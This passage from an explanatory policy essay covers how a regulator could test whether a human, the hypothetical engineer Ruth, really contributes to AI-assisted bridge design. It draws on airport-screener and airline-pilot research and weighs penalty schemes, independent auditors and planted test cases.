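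Another weakness is that some test images seem unrealistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 test images and found that 34% looked artificial in some way or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners might learn to look for signs of a fake rather than for weapons.

Someone who pressed the button for every bag would also get full marks on a score based only on detection. Buser and colleagues could not measure false alarms with the airport's data. Ruth's examiner should count how many good designs she rejects, as well as how many dangerous ones.

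### Manual flying for pilots

Planted cases show whether a person is paying attention now. Aviation regulators also worry about whether pilots could still fly if the automation failed.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots' ability to read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, although only two said they ever practised with all the automation off. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. With full automation, they reported thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% without the autopilot or its guidance display.

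US rules already reflect the difference between the two kinds of skill. Casner and colleagues explain that a pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight without passengers, but the limit for flying by instruments, which is more mentally demanding, is six months.

In a 2017 safety alert, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, also urged airlines to include manual flying in their policies, training and proficiency checks. *Maintaining Manual Skills* (Werfelman, 2017) describes the alert as encouraging pilots to fly by hand in suitable conditions. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) gives fuller guidance. Airlines don't have to follow either document. A draft of the 2022 guidance warned of a "gap" between pilots' proficiency and what they might suddenly need to do by hand, according to AVweb's *FAA Urges More Stick Time For Airline, Charter Pilots*.

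Some evidence suggests that practice matters for hand control too. *Flying the Needles* (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand, and accuracy differed between groups with different amounts of practice. But the groups also differed in rank and in whether they flew short or long routes, so practice may not explain the whole difference. Neither study compared airlines that followed the FAA's advice with airlines that did not, so they cannot show how much the advice helps.

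Ruth's work is mostly mental, so her skills are probably the kind that fade faster. Requiring her to design a few bridges each year without the AI would let the regulator measure her skill. It would not prove that she contributes when she uses the AI, because a skilled person can still contribute little, as a good pilot does when the autopilot lands the plane.

### When Ruth makes the bridges worse

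The hardest case is a person who works hard, makes real decisions and lowers the quality of the result. Suppose Ruth changes 15% of the firm's bridges, and engineers score the bridges at 93 with her and 95 without her.

The regulator should first find out why. If Ruth pays extra to save trees and the engineers scored only cost and strength, the "loss" may be a difference of taste. The examiner could show residents both versions without saying which is hers. If they prefer Ruth's, the score was wrong. If they agree hers is worse, the regulator has three main options.

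*Withdrawing the licence* stops the damage. But a firm that wants to keep its tax advantage would have a reason to use a weaker AI, so that Ruth looks useful. If AI eventually beats every team that includes a person, this policy would also close every hybrid the law was meant to protect.

*Taxing by degree* would make the penalty proportional to the shortfall, much as Bostrom's tax on outsourcing could. With a full tax of 40 per bridge and a floor of 10%, the tax on a firm below the floor could be:

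*tax* = 40 × (1 − *contribution* / 10%)

Under a sliding tax, a firm whose human contribution measures 9% would pay 4 instead of 40. In the earlier footbridge example, Ruth's firm would then charge 134 and could still compete with the taxed pure AI at 140. An all-or-nothing tax would raise its price to 170 over a difference that might be due to chance. But under a sliding tax, a nominal firm could gain by faking only part of the contribution. Its costs are 102 before tax, so it could undersell Ruth's 130 by faking anything more than 3%, while an all-or-nothing tax would require it to fake the full 10%. A sliding tax based on how many bridges Ruth changes would also reward her for making them worse.

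*Allowing the loss* means accepting it in exchange for human control. This makes sense if lawmakers want human values to determine decisions, since people who may decide only when they agree with the AI have no real authority. But the people who use the bridge bear the loss, and they may not have agreed to it.

A sensible compromise would hold every bridge to the same safety standard, which Ruth could not override. Above that standard, the law could tolerate a limited increase in cost or loss of convenience, and use the sliding tax for firms just below the floor. This compromise would not help lawmakers who want people to be needed, because a firm doesn't need someone who makes its bridges worse. Those lawmakers would do better to pay for retraining or support her income directly.

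Any penalty should apply to the firm's status, never to a person's implant. Someone who speaks through an implant must be able to keep using it after failing a contribution test at work.

### Who could run the tests

The firm cannot credibly certify itself. The AI's supplier understands the system best, but it sells more if its customers pass. That leaves a government laboratory or independent auditors.

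The European Union already approves independent validators for aviation security. They must declare that they have not worked for the company they inspect in the past two years, have no financial interest in the result and have had no related business with the company in the past year. They inspect operations on site, and their approval expires after at most five years. A regulator of hybrid systems could copy these conditions. It should also assign auditors itself, because firms that choose their own would look for lenient ones.

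| Test | What the examiner needs | Who must provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on bandwidth and time | The measured speed of the link, and the person's workload across all employers | Device maker and employers |
| Decision record | The full log, with hashes sent at the time | Firm |
| Removal test | A copy of the AI version, settings and files, and a way to replace the human's input | AI supplier and firm |
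| Planted cases | A way to insert false designs and stop anyone from building them | One trusted manager |

The removal test will probably cause the most conflict because a supplier may refuse to hand over a valuable AI. The examiner could instead run the tests on the supplier's computers, without revealing which runs contain substitute inputs. The supplier would have to keep each certified version available so that the next examiner could repeat the test. Planted cases need at least one insider, just as each airport system has an administrator. That person must not warn Ruth.

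Examiners will probably use AI to read the logs and score the bridges, so some may approve whatever it reports. The regulator could check for this by secretly adding to their caseloads some systems whose humans are known to be nominal. If an examiner's AI wrongly passes one of these systems, the examiner should be able to find the mistake.
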